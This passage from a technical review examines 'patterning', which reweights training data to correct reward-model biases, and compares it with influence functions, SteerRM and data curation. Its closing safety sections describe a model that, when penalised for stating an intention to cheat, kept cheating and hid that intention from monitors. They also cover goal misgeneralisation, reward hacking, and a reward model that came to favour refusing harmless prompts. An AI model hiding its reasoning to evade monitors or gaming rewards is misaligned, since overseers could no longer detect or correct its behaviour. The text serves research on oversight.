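In chat, the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared, and Hard gained 11 points more than Easy lost. This is the best evidence that patterning removed a bias. But both splits ended more than eight points below Normal, so the retrained models probably still responded to style. They may have rated long answers higher on some prompts and short ones higher on others, which would lower the Easy and Hard scores equally.

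Nothing changed in code. The models still barely distinguished correct code from incorrect code when the styles matched, and they still scored the more elaborate answer higher. On the harmless but alarming prompts, the bias reversed, with Hard ending 37 points above Easy. The same target therefore removed the bias in chat but not in code, and badly overcorrected it in part of the safety section. A developer who looked only at the overall score, which fell by 0.4 points, would have missed these differences.

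Judging the result by benchmark scores is also open to a more general objection. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that suppressing one bias in a reward model can make a language model trained against it exploit another. They trained a small language model with a reward model and a penalty on length. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

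They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved or been overcorrected, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. This is because training shifts a language model towards high-scoring answers that may not resemble those in the benchmark, and which answers it reaches depends on the starting model. In their proof, the same change to the same reward model succeeds with one starting model and fails with another, while every benchmark score stays the same.

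Lamparth and colleagues say that both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 have this limitation. Their theorem concerns methods that reduce a reward model's reliance on one named feature, and patterning is slightly different, but the limitation still applies here because it lies in the benchmarks. To show that a bias is gone, they recommend using the reward model from before and after the change to train a language model or select among its answers, and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of those answers. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model against their reward models. As a next step, they suggest defining the observables on a language model trained that way.

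RM-Bench gives some indication of what would happen. Across four reward models, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the reward models' RM-Bench scores and the performance of language models trained with them on tasks such as maths and code. With so few models, though, the correlation was not statistically significant.

### Tracing a side effect to 2,112 pairs

The largest side effect was the 44.1-point fall on the Easy comparisons for harmless but alarming prompts. In these comparisons, the correct answer is a detailed, helpful reply and the incorrect one is a shorter refusal. After retraining, the reward model chose the correct answer only about half the time. A language model trained against it might well learn to refuse harmless requests.

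Patterning attaches a weight to each training pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the training data. They suspected pairs with the same structure as the failed comparisons, so they searched the training answers for typical refusal phrases and compared average weights.

| Which answer is a refusal | Pairs | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68,510 | 0.99 |
| Chosen only | 2,384 | 0.96 |
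| Rejected only | 3,466 | 0.51 |
| Both | 148 | 0.88 |

Pairs that teach a model to refuse had kept their weight, while pairs that teach it not to refuse had lost almost half of theirs. The loss was greatest in the 2,112 pairs where the chosen answer had more than twice as many words as the refusal. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 1.07 for pairs where the chosen answer was no longer than the refusal. More than a quarter of the 2,112 pairs had negative weights, so retraining on those taught the model that the refusal was better.

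Length accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the drop from the overall average weight of 0.97 to 0.27, since pairs whose answers differed as much in length, but whose rejected answer was not a refusal, had an average weight of 0.56. The rest of the drop is specific to refusals. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from the harmless prompts in WildGuard, a collection of safety prompts. In one, the user asks, as part of an adventure story, how two characters could put out a campfire without attracting attention. The chosen answer describes smothering it with earth and wet leaves, and the rejected answer is a refusal.

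To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues reset the weights of these pairs to 1, kept the other weights and retrained with five seeds. The drop in accuracy on Easy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the drop on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5. The overall gain on Hard was as large as before, at 14.6 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 did not change. Accuracy averaged over the three splits was 68.1 per cent, higher than for both the original models and the first patterned ones.

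This is stronger evidence than the table of weights, because the experiment involved changing the suspected cause and observing the result. Less than 3 per cent of the training data was responsible for about two-thirds of the damage. The remaining third may come from the many other pairs that lost weight because their chosen answer was long. No comparison run reset an equal number of lopsided pairs without refusals, so it isn't certain how much the refusals themselves mattered.

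The diagnosis also needed a person to guess what to look for. The benchmark showed which comparisons had failed, and the form of those comparisons suggested what to search for. A side effect on something outside the benchmark would not have produced any failed comparisons to start from.

### A target with fifteen parts

Besides repairing the fault by resetting weights by hand, Wang and colleagues tried to prevent it by giving patterning a more detailed target. They used fifteen observables, the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard for each of the five subjects. For each subject, the target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by the same amount while holding the Normal loss fixed. They set α to 350.

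| Subject | Requested change in loss | Change on Easy | Change on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Maths | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmful prompts | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Harmless but alarming prompts | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

The collapse on harmless prompts didn't happen. Accuracy on Hard rose by 10.2 points overall, less than with the simpler target, but accuracy on Easy fell by only 5.6 points, and overall accuracy on RM-Bench improved by 1.7 points. The weights had almost no correlation with the difference in length between the two answers, whereas with the three-part target the correlation had been −0.23, the strongest for any surface feature the researchers checked. Among pairs of similar length, bullet points, headings and other formatting hardly mattered in either answer, so the three-part target had mostly acted on length, although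 RM-Bench also varies formatting.

The requested amounts predicted the results poorly. Code had the largest request but barely changed, while maths had half that request and changed the most. Some of this reflects how much room there was to improve, since the models already handled harmful prompts almost perfectly. But code had plenty of room, with accuracy on Hard below 30 per cent.

The finer target also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, three times as much as the simpler one did. Wang and colleagues don't establish why, but the weights were more extreme, with a standard deviation of 0.92, and 18.1 per cent of pairs had their labels swapped. About 30 per cent of the pairs come from Magpie Ultra, where the chosen answers are reasonable and the rejected ones are often garbled. These pairs lower most of the benchmark losses, but they help on Easy more than on Hard, so patterning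 also reduced their weight.

Another possibility is that using fifteen observables fitted the weights too closely to RM-Bench. Such overfitting could improve results on RM-Bench, which defines the target, while worsening them on RewardBench 2. Retraining with the same weights shuffled at random among the pairs would help to distinguish these explanations. If the RewardBench 2 score fell just as far, the extreme weights and swapped labels would be enough to explain the drop.

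### Transfer to other models

The weights came from measurements on one model, but they might reflect properties of the data that matter for other models too. To test this, Wang and colleagues used the same weights, without calculating new susceptibilities, to train reward models from the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the larger Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each number below is the average change over five seeds, in percentage points.

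| Model | Target | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Three-part | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fifteen-part | −9.3 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Three-part | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Fifteen-part | −1.1 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-part | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fifteen-part | −3.9 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

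Within the Gemma family, the three-part weights worked about as well on two other models as on the original. A developer could therefore measure susceptibilities on a small model and use the weights to train a much larger one. The result also suggests that the weights were not mostly sampling noise and did not just reflect accidents of one model's trained parameters. In either case, they should not have moved the other two models by a similar amount.

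For Llama, the gains on Hard were less than twice their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. Models in the same family have similar designs and training, and the weights evidently depend on something they share. The fifteen-part target still lowered Llama's RewardBench 2 score as much as it lowered Gemma's, with almost none of the benefit. This suggests that the drop came from general damage to the training data, since an effect tied to Gemma's internal structure should have shrunk along with the gain.

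### The double use of the benchmark

Wang and colleagues calculated the weights to change the losses on the same RM-Bench comparisons that they later used as the test, so some of the gain may be specific to those comparisons.

This is probably a small problem with the three-part target, because each observable is an average over almost 4,000 comparisons and three numbers can't contain much information about individual prompts. The risk is greater with fifteen observables, because the chat observables each cover only 387 comparisons. Computing the weights from half of the prompts and testing on the other half would measure the effect directly. The test answers would still all be GPT-4o's versions of the three styles, though, and a reward model might learn to treat those differently from long answers in general.

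RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but Wang and colleagues looked at its scores when they chose the targets and strengths, and therefore describe it as a validation set. Choosing settings partly by their scores tends to inflate those scores, so the true drops in score may be somewhat larger than 1.4 and 4.3 points.

### Far beyond small changes

The changes to the data were far outside the range where linear response is guaranteed to hold. With β at about 0.004 and α at 250, the multiplier αβ on the target was 1.0, so the formula predicted that the Hard loss would fall by 2. Loss cannot go below zero, so this was possible only if the Hard loss started above 2. A model that guessed on every comparison would have a loss of only 0.69.

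Wang and colleagues regard it as an experimental finding, not a consequence of the theory, that the computed direction still works at this strength.

A gentler setting, with a target of (4, −1, −2) and a strength of 100, allows a rough check on the direction. The formula predicted that the Easy loss would rise by 1.6 and the Hard loss would fall by 0.8. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell by 6.8 points on Easy and rose by 9.2 on Hard. Both changes had the right sign, but the larger one was on Hard, whereas the formula had predicted a change twice as large on Easy. Going from this setting to the main one should have increased the effect on Easy by a quarter and the effect on Hard by two and a half times. Instead, the effect on Easy doubled and the effect on Hard grew by half. This isn't a strict test, because accuracy need not change in proportion to loss, but it suggests that patterning at this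 strength controls whether each split improves or worsens, but not the relative sizes of the changes.

The gentler setting also offered a better trade-off in some respects, with about two-thirds of the stronger setting's gain on Hard, half its loss on Easy, and no measurable loss on RewardBench 2. Reaching the stronger effect through several small steps, recomputing susceptibilities after each, would take a lot of compute, since the single sampling run in this experiment took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

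## Whether simpler methods do as well

Using 2,000 GPU-hours to compute susceptibilities makes sense only if a calculation that needs less compute would have chosen worse weights. Statisticians have been able to estimate the effect of a single training example since the 1970s, and developers have several other ways to reduce a reward model's bias towards style.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. At a minimum of the loss, the pulls of all the examples cancel out. Extra weight on one example upsets the balance, and the network's weights shift to reduce that example's loss until the curvature of the total loss stops them. The effect on an observable φ is

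influence = −(gradient of φ) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Take a model with one weight, where the curvature is 1, the example's gradient is 0.5 and the gradient of φ is 2. The influence is −1, so raising the example's weight by 0.1 lowers φ by about 0.1.

In a neural network, H generally has no inverse. A common remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Damping of 9 would shrink the influence in the example from −1 to −0.1, so the result can depend heavily on the constant the researcher chooses. H is also far too large to compute in full. EK-FAC, a leading method, approximates it layer by layer, using products of smaller matrices. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections before correcting for curvature. Gradient similarity, the simplest method, leaves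 H out and takes the dot product of the two gradients.

### The Bayesian version

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replaced the single minimum with the local posterior. Their Bayesian influence function is

−Cov(φ, loss on the example),

which is almost the per-example susceptibility. The only difference, apart from constant factors, is that a susceptibility first subtracts the average loss over all the data, because weight given to one example has to come from the others.

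Kreer and colleagues show that in a regular model the local version agrees, to leading order, with the damped influence function. The pull γ that keeps samples near the trained weights acts as the damping. The Bayesian version avoids inverting H, but its result still depends on the choice of γ.

It can also detect effects that the damped influence function misses. Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts w² for every input, and the correct answers to its two training examples are 1 and −1. If the loss on each example is ½(answer − w²)², the total loss is 1 + w⁴, which is lowest at w = 0. Both examples have zero gradient there, so the damped influence function is zero for any amount of damping. Yet raising the weight of the first example by 0.1 moves the best prediction from 0 to 0.048.

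With a flat prior and β = 1, the posterior is proportional to exp(−w⁴). The Bayesian influences on the prediction are then 0.051 for the first example and −0.220 for the second. They don't sum to zero because extra weight on either example also narrows the posterior. Subtracting the average loss removes this shared effect and leaves susceptibilities of 0.136 and −0.136.

### What susceptibilities add

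Whether a classical influence function does as well depends most on the choice of observable. For the bracket task and the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet used excess losses, which have zero gradient at a minimum. Every example therefore has zero classical influence on them, and only the higher-order part of the covariance is informative. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility for a single attention head's excess loss as a kind of rate of change of the local learning coefficient, which a classical influence function can't provide.

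The reward-model experiment did not use this advantage. Its observables were benchmark losses, which generally have non-zero gradients at the trained weights, so EK-FAC or gradient similarity could have supplied the matrix's entries instead. Hitchcock and colleagues also used only dataset losses as observables. Wang and Murfet say that patterning differs from influence functions mainly because it targets a model's internals. Wang and colleagues accept that patterning can be read as influence-based data curation on the posterior.

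Solving for several observables at once is useful, but it doesn't depend on susceptibilities either, because the pseudo-inverse works on any table of estimated effects. Other researchers have already used influence functions in reverse. Infusion, a method cited by Wang and colleagues, uses EK-FAC to calculate small edits to training documents that will cause a chosen behaviour after retraining. Its developers present it as a way to poison training data.

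EK-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer, which leaves an error that more data can't remove, and it handles only linear and convolutional layers. Sampling avoids the Hessian and works with any differentiable network. In principle, more draws make it more accurate, but in practice SGLD has its own biases, which could be worse than EK-FAC's.

### Direct comparisons

To test several methods of estimating influence, Kreer and colleagues trained 100 networks on random subsets of the data. For each method, they predicted each network's losses on test examples by adding up the estimated influences, then computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which would be 1 for a perfect method.

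On CIFAR10, with an image classifier of about 2 million weights, the Bayesian version and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both beat TRAK and gradient similarity. The Bayesian version was slightly ahead with less data and slightly behind with more. EK-FAC was about five times faster. The scores also varied considerably between sets of runs. Kreer and colleagues say this could mean that the test is unreliable or that influence functions in general miss much of the true effect of individual examples.

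The Bayesian version did worse on a language model. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, EK-FAC scored 0.221, gradient similarity 0.198 and the Bayesian version 0.110, with standard deviations of about 0.11 to 0.13. The Bayesian score was the best from a wide search over sampler settings, so an unlucky choice of settings doesn't explain the gap. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to current sampling methods and expect better samplers to close it.

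This result is unfavourable for patterning, because a dot product of gradients, which needs no sampling and no Hessian, predicted the effects of changing a language model's data better than the covariance did. The test doesn't settle which works better for patterning, since dropping random halves of the data is different from reweighting it towards a target. Errors on individual examples may also partly average out when the observable is the loss on thousands of comparisons. The susceptibility did do better than a dot product of gradients in the percolation experiment, but only at ranking a few values of one parameter.

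### Suppressing formatting inside the model

A developer can also correct a reward model without changing its training data. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to remove the model's response to Markdown formatting. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then strip out the formatting without changing the words. They ran both versions through the reward model to find autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the formatted one. Most of these were in the first few layers. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets the ten features that best fit this pattern to zero and passes the edited activity on to the rest of the network.

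Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on the Easy split and 1.0 on the Normal split. When Sun and colleagues picked the features using RM-Bench's answers, one model's gain on Hard increased from 9.2 to 13.2 points. This version is closer to patterning, which also used the benchmark to design the correction.

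Wang and colleagues give SteerRM's largest gain on Hard as 13.2 points, but Sun and colleagues report larger gains from applying features found in one reward model to others. One model, URM, gained 14.2 points, the same as patterning, and its overall score rose slightly. Another, Tulu, gained 28.4 points, but its overall score fell by 6.5.

| Method | Reward model | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
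|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three-part target | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Patterning, fifteen-part target | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| SteerRM, features from written pairs | Tulu (Llama 3.1 8B) | −5.5 | +10.3 | +1.6 | Not reported |
| SteerRM, features from RM-Bench | Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | −6.9 | +13.2 | +2.0 | Not reported |
| SteerRM, features from another model | URM (Llama 3.1 8B) | −11.2 | +14.2 | +0.6 | Not reported |
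| SteerRM, features from another model | Tulu (Llama 3.1 8B) | −37.7 | +28.4 | −6.5 | Not reported |

The gain in Hard accuracy is a poor measure by itself, because a method can raise Hard accuracy by reversing the bias. Sun and colleagues show this with a cruder method, which subtracts the average difference in activity between formatted and plain answers. It raised one model's Hard accuracy by 34 points, to 81.5 per cent, but cut Easy accuracy from 88.9 to 20.8 per cent and Normal from 74.9 to 54.0 per cent.

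On RM-Bench overall, SteerRM at its best does at least as well as patterning, and it needs no retraining. But the rows in the table come from different base models and, in some cases, different training data. Models that start with a stronger bias also have more room to improve. The closest comparison is on Gemma 2 2B, where the transferred three-part weights raised the Hard score by 16.0 points and lowered the overall score by 1.0, while SteerRM raised the Hard score by 5.7 and the overall score by 0.4. Even there, the two reward models were trained differently. Sun and colleagues did not test SteerRM on RewardBench 2, where most of the harm from the fifteen-part target appeared.

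SteerRM targets Markdown, whereas the three-part patterning weights mostly affected length. One of the three kinds of Hard comparison pairs a short correct answer with a long incorrect one, both in plain text, so SteerRM has no Markdown to suppress. A developer could use both methods on the same model.

SteerRM requires someone to name the bias and produce pairs of answers that differ only in that respect. Sun and colleagues did this for politeness as well. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent, and suppressing the features for politeness raised it to 66.0. Patterning needs only a benchmark that shows the bias, which could be an advantage for faults that are hard to isolate in pairs of answers. Length and formatting are easy to isolate, so the reward-model experiment doesn't test this possible advantage.

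### Reweighting by length alone

Wang and colleagues tested whether length alone would be enough by retraining the model once with each pair weighted by the difference in length between its two answers. The weight fell steadily as the chosen answer became longer relative to the rejected one, except that pairs with unusually large or small length differences kept a weight of 1.

This overshot badly, raising accuracy on Hard from 42.0 to 72.0 per cent but lowering it on Easy from 87.6 to 46.3 and on RewardBench 2 from 74.0 to 64.6. In a matching run, patterning gained 12.2 points on Hard but lost 13.6 on Easy and 1.5 on RewardBench 2.

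The length-only weights were also far more extreme than patterning's. A pair whose length difference was one standard deviation above average got a weight of about −1.5, and one that was one standard deviation below got about 3.4. Patterning's weights also fell with length on average, but the length-only weights fell about 19 times as steeply. Wang and colleagues describe the baseline as an untuned, matched probe and acknowledge that a different strength might give a stable trade-off.

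One can roughly allow for the difference in strength by assuming that all the effects shrink in proportion. A length-only correction that gained 12.2 points on Hard would then lose 16.8 points on Easy and 3.8 on RewardBench 2. This is still worse than patterning, but by much less, and a gentler correction might do less damage for each point gained. The experiment rules out one crude use of length, but a tuned version could still come close to patterning.

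### Collecting better data

Developers usually deal with these biases by collecting more preference pairs and discarding the bad ones. The largest effort that Wang and colleagues cite is Skywork-Reward-V2, whose developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. One resulting model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 86.5 per cent on Hard. A version that used the 40-million-pair set scored 93.5 per cent on Hard, 96.9 on Normal and 97.6 on Easy.

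No reweighting result comes close to this, and curation achieved it without losing accuracy on Easy. Curation also improved accuracy on Normal, where style is matched, so these models are better at judging content as well as less biased. Even the smallest model in the series, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 54.8 per cent on Hard, close to the 56.6 per cent of the patterned nine-billion-weight model, and it scored higher than that model on Easy and Normal.

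But this comparison is mostly between datasets. The curated set has 26 million pairs, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues reweighted, and the base models also differ. Patterning is meant to get more out of pairs a developer already has, and Wang and colleagues point out that developers could apply it to a curated dataset too. It is unclear whether reweighting would still help there, because a model that already scores above 93 per cent on every split has little bias left for RM-Bench to measure.

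### What the measurements cost

In the induction experiment, measuring susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. In the reward-model experiment, each new target required a full retraining in addition to the 2,000 GPU-hours of measurement.

Most of the computation in measuring the reward model went into evaluating the training pairs. Wang and colleagues took 400 draws and evaluated the loss on all 74,508 pairs at each one, about 30 million evaluations in total. Training goes through the pairs only once. If training on a pair takes three times as much computation as evaluating it, a common rule of thumb, the measurement took roughly 130 times as much as a training run. Moving the sampler between draws took much less computation than the evaluations, at 12,000 steps on batches of 16 pairs.

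Gradient similarity would need one gradient per pair, about as much computation as a single training run, and could handle all three observables in the same pass. EK-FAC would also have to fit its approximation to H. The Bayesian version is faster in a different situation. On the largest Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, Kreer and colleagues found it about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but they measured the influence of only 400 training sequences on 18 test sequences, so EK-FAC had little chance to make up the time spent on fitting. They did no retraining at that size, so the comparison covers speed but not accuracy. They conclude that the method suits large models with small datasets, or cases that need a separate influence for every token. The induction experiment needed token-level weights, but the reward-model experiment needed only one weight per pair.

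Transferring weights between models could reduce the compute needed. If compute grows in proportion to model size, measuring susceptibilities directly on Gemma 2 27B would have taken about 6,000 GPU-hours. Transferring weights from the 9B model avoided this. Measuring on the 2B model might take only about 500 GPU-hours. But Wang and colleagues measured only on the 9B model, so they did not test whether weights from the 2B model would work on larger ones. The transfer to Llama was also weak.

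A second model could also predict most of the susceptibilities, as Wang and Murfet suggest. Evaluating the pairs takes most of the computation, so measuring only a tenth of them would reduce the total by nearly 90 per cent, before adding the computation the predictor needs. However, the predictor's errors would add to the sampler's.

### The comparison that is missing

The reward-model experiment never compared susceptibilities with another way of estimating the matrix of each training pair's effect on each benchmark loss. A controlled test would compute weights using susceptibilities, EK-FAC and gradient similarity, while keeping Gemma 2 9B, the 74,508 pairs, the target and the pseudo-inverse fixed. Researchers would scale all three sets of weights to the same spread, treat negative weights identically and retrain with the same five seeds. They would also test a length-only version tuned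 as carefully as patterning was, and apply SteerRM to the original reward model.

They would score the models on held-out RM-Bench prompts and on a benchmark that nobody had used to choose settings. They would then compare the gains on Hard at equal losses on Easy and on the independent benchmark. If gradient similarity did as well as susceptibilities, the sampling would have been unnecessary for this problem, though it could still be needed for observables such as the LLC.

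## What safety use would require

Researchers have used patterning to strengthen or weaken a circuit, to shift networks between two bracket rules and to reduce a reward model's bias towards long answers. In an appendix to their first paper on the method, Wang and Murfet propose uses more relevant to safety. Developers could make an unwanted solution more complex, so that training finds it less often. They could also stop a network from responding to patterns in the data associated with deception or power-seeking. Wang and Murfet call these uses prospective. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tried either on a model with such a fault.

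### From bracket rules to unwanted goals

To raise the complexity of an unwanted solution, researchers would extend the bracket experiment by replacing its two rules with an intended goal and an unwanted one.

The other use is to turn a prohibition into a patterning target. Wang and Murfet's example is that no component should respond to deception patterns in the data. They argue that deleting the text that contains these patterns can't replace this approach, because a single pattern runs through many examples, and careless filtering could miss some of them or damage the network's response to other patterns.

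Steering a component's response to a deception pattern is harder than steering any kind of target tried so far. The response is itself a susceptibility, which is a covariance, so researchers need to know how that covariance changes when the data changes. This depends on how three quantities vary together: the observable, the loss on the deception pattern and the loss on the example that gains weight. No published experiment appears to have built a matrix from such three-way terms.

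"No response" may also be the wrong target. In the induction experiment, the models that largely stopped responding to repeated sequences also became worse at predicting text. A network that doesn't respond to deception might fail to recognise it, and a safe assistant should be able to tell when someone is lying. Developers presumably want a network that recognises deception but doesn't practise it, a goal the proposed constraint does not express.

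### When a simpler policy wins

Wang and Murfet base their concern about unwanted goals on a result in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. Regret takes the place of loss in this setting. The regret of a policy, the network's rule for choosing actions, is the gap between the best achievable average reward and the average reward the policy earns.

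Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, define a posterior over policies that is proportional to the prior times exp(−nβ·Gₙ(w)), where Gₙ is the estimated regret over n episodes. The episodes may come from earlier versions of the policy. To correct for this, each one counts in proportion to how much more probable it is under the policy being judged than under the policy that produced it. They prove that the free energy then has the familiar form, with regret in place of loss:

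F ≈ n·Gₙ(w₀) + λ·log n.

A simple policy with higher regret can therefore beat a complex one with lower regret until n reaches a critical value n*, which satisfies

n*/log n* = (difference in LLC)/(difference in regret).

Two of the theorem's conditions matter for safety. First, no possible episode may earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This is true in a deterministic environment if the network can represent the best policy, but it generally fails where luck affects how much a policy earns. Second, the variance of the regret estimate must meet a condition that holds automatically for the best policies but has to be checked separately for a policy that is only locally best. An unwanted policy with higher regret is only locally best, so the theorem alone does not establish the comparison that the safety argument uses.

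### The cheese in the corner

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Shorter paths give larger rewards. With a discount factor of 0.98, reaching the cheese on the 11th step gives a reward of 0.82, and reaching it on the 21st gives 0.67. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and on a random square in the rest. They trained 25 networks in this setting and estimated the LLC at several checkpoints in each stage.

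| Stage | Policy | Mean LLC estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
| 2 | Take a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 329 (85) |

Regret stayed roughly level within each stage and fell quickly between stages, while the LLC estimate rose. If training had stopped at stage 2, the mouse would have headed competently for the wrong place, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

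The formula can be used to estimate how long such a policy could last. The LLC estimates for stages 2 and 3 differ by about 203. If their regrets differed by 0.05, the posterior would put more weight on the corner policy until about 43,000 episodes, and if they differed by 0.005, until about 530,000. Both policies perform equally well when the cheese is in the corner, so the difference in regret is proportional to the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese. An unwanted policy that fails only in rare situations could therefore persist through a lot of training.

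The experiment does not show that the low LLC kept the networks at stage 2. A policy that goes to the cheese must distinguish more situations, so it may need more precise weights however it is trained, and gradient descent may simply take longer to find it. A better test would change the LLC of the corner policy without changing its regret, then measure how long networks keep that policy. Changing how often the cheese appears away from the corner wouldn't do this, because it changes the regret. That change is also the obvious fix for anyone who already knows about the fault.

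Elliott and colleagues propose applying susceptibilities and patterning to reinforcement learning by changing the starting situations or the reward instead of the data. In the November 2026 version of their paper this is still future work, and no other group appears to have published it.

Reweighting episodes would be difficult when they are long, and a language model working as an agent may take thousands of steps. If a policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each of 100 actions in an episode as the policy that produced it, the episode counts about 13,800 times as much. A few episodes would then dominate every average.

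### Specifying the target

Patterning does not specify what the network should learn. For style, the target came from RM-Bench, which varies an answer's style while keeping its substance fixed. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy and reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) to be harder to specify, because both are hard to separate from signs of real quality.

Suppose users state an opinion in 100 prompts and are right in 70 of them. An observable that measures only how often the model agrees would count 70 good answers as faults. It would be better to use separate observables for prompts where the user is wrong and prompts where the user is right, and to reduce agreement only on the first. But then somebody has to know whether the user is right, which is possible only for questions people can check.

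Hitchcock and colleagues avoided this difficulty in the percolation experiment because they had an exact rule for identifying critical sites. Nobody has a comparable rule for identifying which words in a long conversation are deceptive.

Two replies try to do without a definition. Wang and colleagues suggest contrasting a more sycophantic dataset with a less sycophantic one. Wang and Murfet suggest studying known cases of misalignment, recording which susceptibilities distinguish them, and turning those signatures into constraints. Either approach could work for faults that resemble the recorded ones. Contrasting datasets also picks up every other difference between them, such as length or topic, unless researchers control for those differences.

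Resolution expresses the hope that scalable oversight will supply targets, but it also predicts that oversight will depend on learning theory. Oversight methods face obstacles unless researchers understand which heuristics a model is likely to learn, and learning theory is supposed to help with that. If both fields are immature, neither can be relied on to provide what the other lacks.

An incomplete target can still be useful. In the reward-model experiment, the first target caused a collapse on harmless but alarming prompts, and a finer target prevented it. Developers can make this kind of correction when they can see the fault, as they could in that experiment's benchmark results. They would miss a fault in a model that behaved well whenever anyone tested it.

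### When the observable moves and the behaviour doesn't

Patterning changes the posterior average of an observable, but a developer cares about what the network does. Even a loss can change without changing any decisions. For example, a reward model has a loss of 0.13 when it scores the better answer 2 points higher than the other, and 0.31 when the gap is 1 point. The loss more than doubles, but the model still prefers the better answer.

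Developers therefore face a trade-off in choosing observables. The loss on a set of prompts is closely tied to behaviour on those prompts, but may be a poor guide to behaviour on other prompts. An internal observable, such as the excess loss of an attention head, may reflect a mechanism that operates on every input, but developers would have to show that changing the observable changes the behaviour they care about. Wang and Murfet say this connection needs further study.

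A small experiment from outside the group shows that a measurement can be informative and still be inadequate for a developer's purpose. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. Truong then made two copies of each of 114 checkpoints and continued training both on the same batches, but with weight decay three times as strong in one copy for the first 200 steps. The response was the difference between the two copies' test losses after 500 steps.

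Three repeats from the same checkpoint varied much less than the checkpoints differed from each other, with a reliability of 0.93 out of a possible 1, so each checkpoint has a characteristic response. Truong then took 15 measurements of each network's weights, internal activity and gradients. Within a training run, adding these measurements to the loss and the size of the weights improved predictions of the response.

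The measurements did worse at finding checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. They seemed to improve the matching by 16.1 per cent, but 30 per cent of placebo tests, in which Truong shuffled the extra information between runs, did at least as well. The 15 measurements did not include susceptibilities, and Truong tested them on a single small task. The difficulty is still relevant to patterning, which measures one finished network and then trains another from the start, because a value that is informative about the first network may not mean the same thing in the second.

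Interventions have changed behaviour in both the bracket networks and the reward models. But one of the bracket interventions worked even though the targeted local learning coefficient moved in the opposite direction to the one intended, so a good result does not show that the change in the observable caused it.

### Steering by a measurement and still trusting it

Using an interpretability measurement in training may also make it unreliable as a check. If training penalises a network whenever a detector finds signs of deception, the penalty can fall because the network stops deceiving or because it deceives in ways the detector misses. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI observed the second outcome when they penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. After enough training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote down its intention to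 do so.

Some safety researchers conclude that developers should keep interpretability signals for auditing and never train on them. Others think methods for shaping a network's internals could be valuable enough to justify careful research, provided that some independent measurements are kept out of training. They disagree partly about how much optimization pressure a given method puts on the measurement.

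Patterning puts less pressure on a network to game the measurement than including a detector in the loss does. When the loss includes a detector, every training step moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the detector's output, even if the property it is meant to detect remains. In one-off patterning, researchers compute the data weights before retraining and then train the network with an ordinary loss on the reweighted data, so nothing in that run rewards the network for a better measurement.

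Choosing among retrained networks by their measurements can bring the problem back. Suppose a developer retrains with 20 different targets, none of which has any effect, and keeps the network with the best measurement. If the measurements vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1, the best will look about 1.9 better than average. Wang and colleagues chose their target and strength by such a sweep, but judged it by benchmark accuracy, not susceptibilities.

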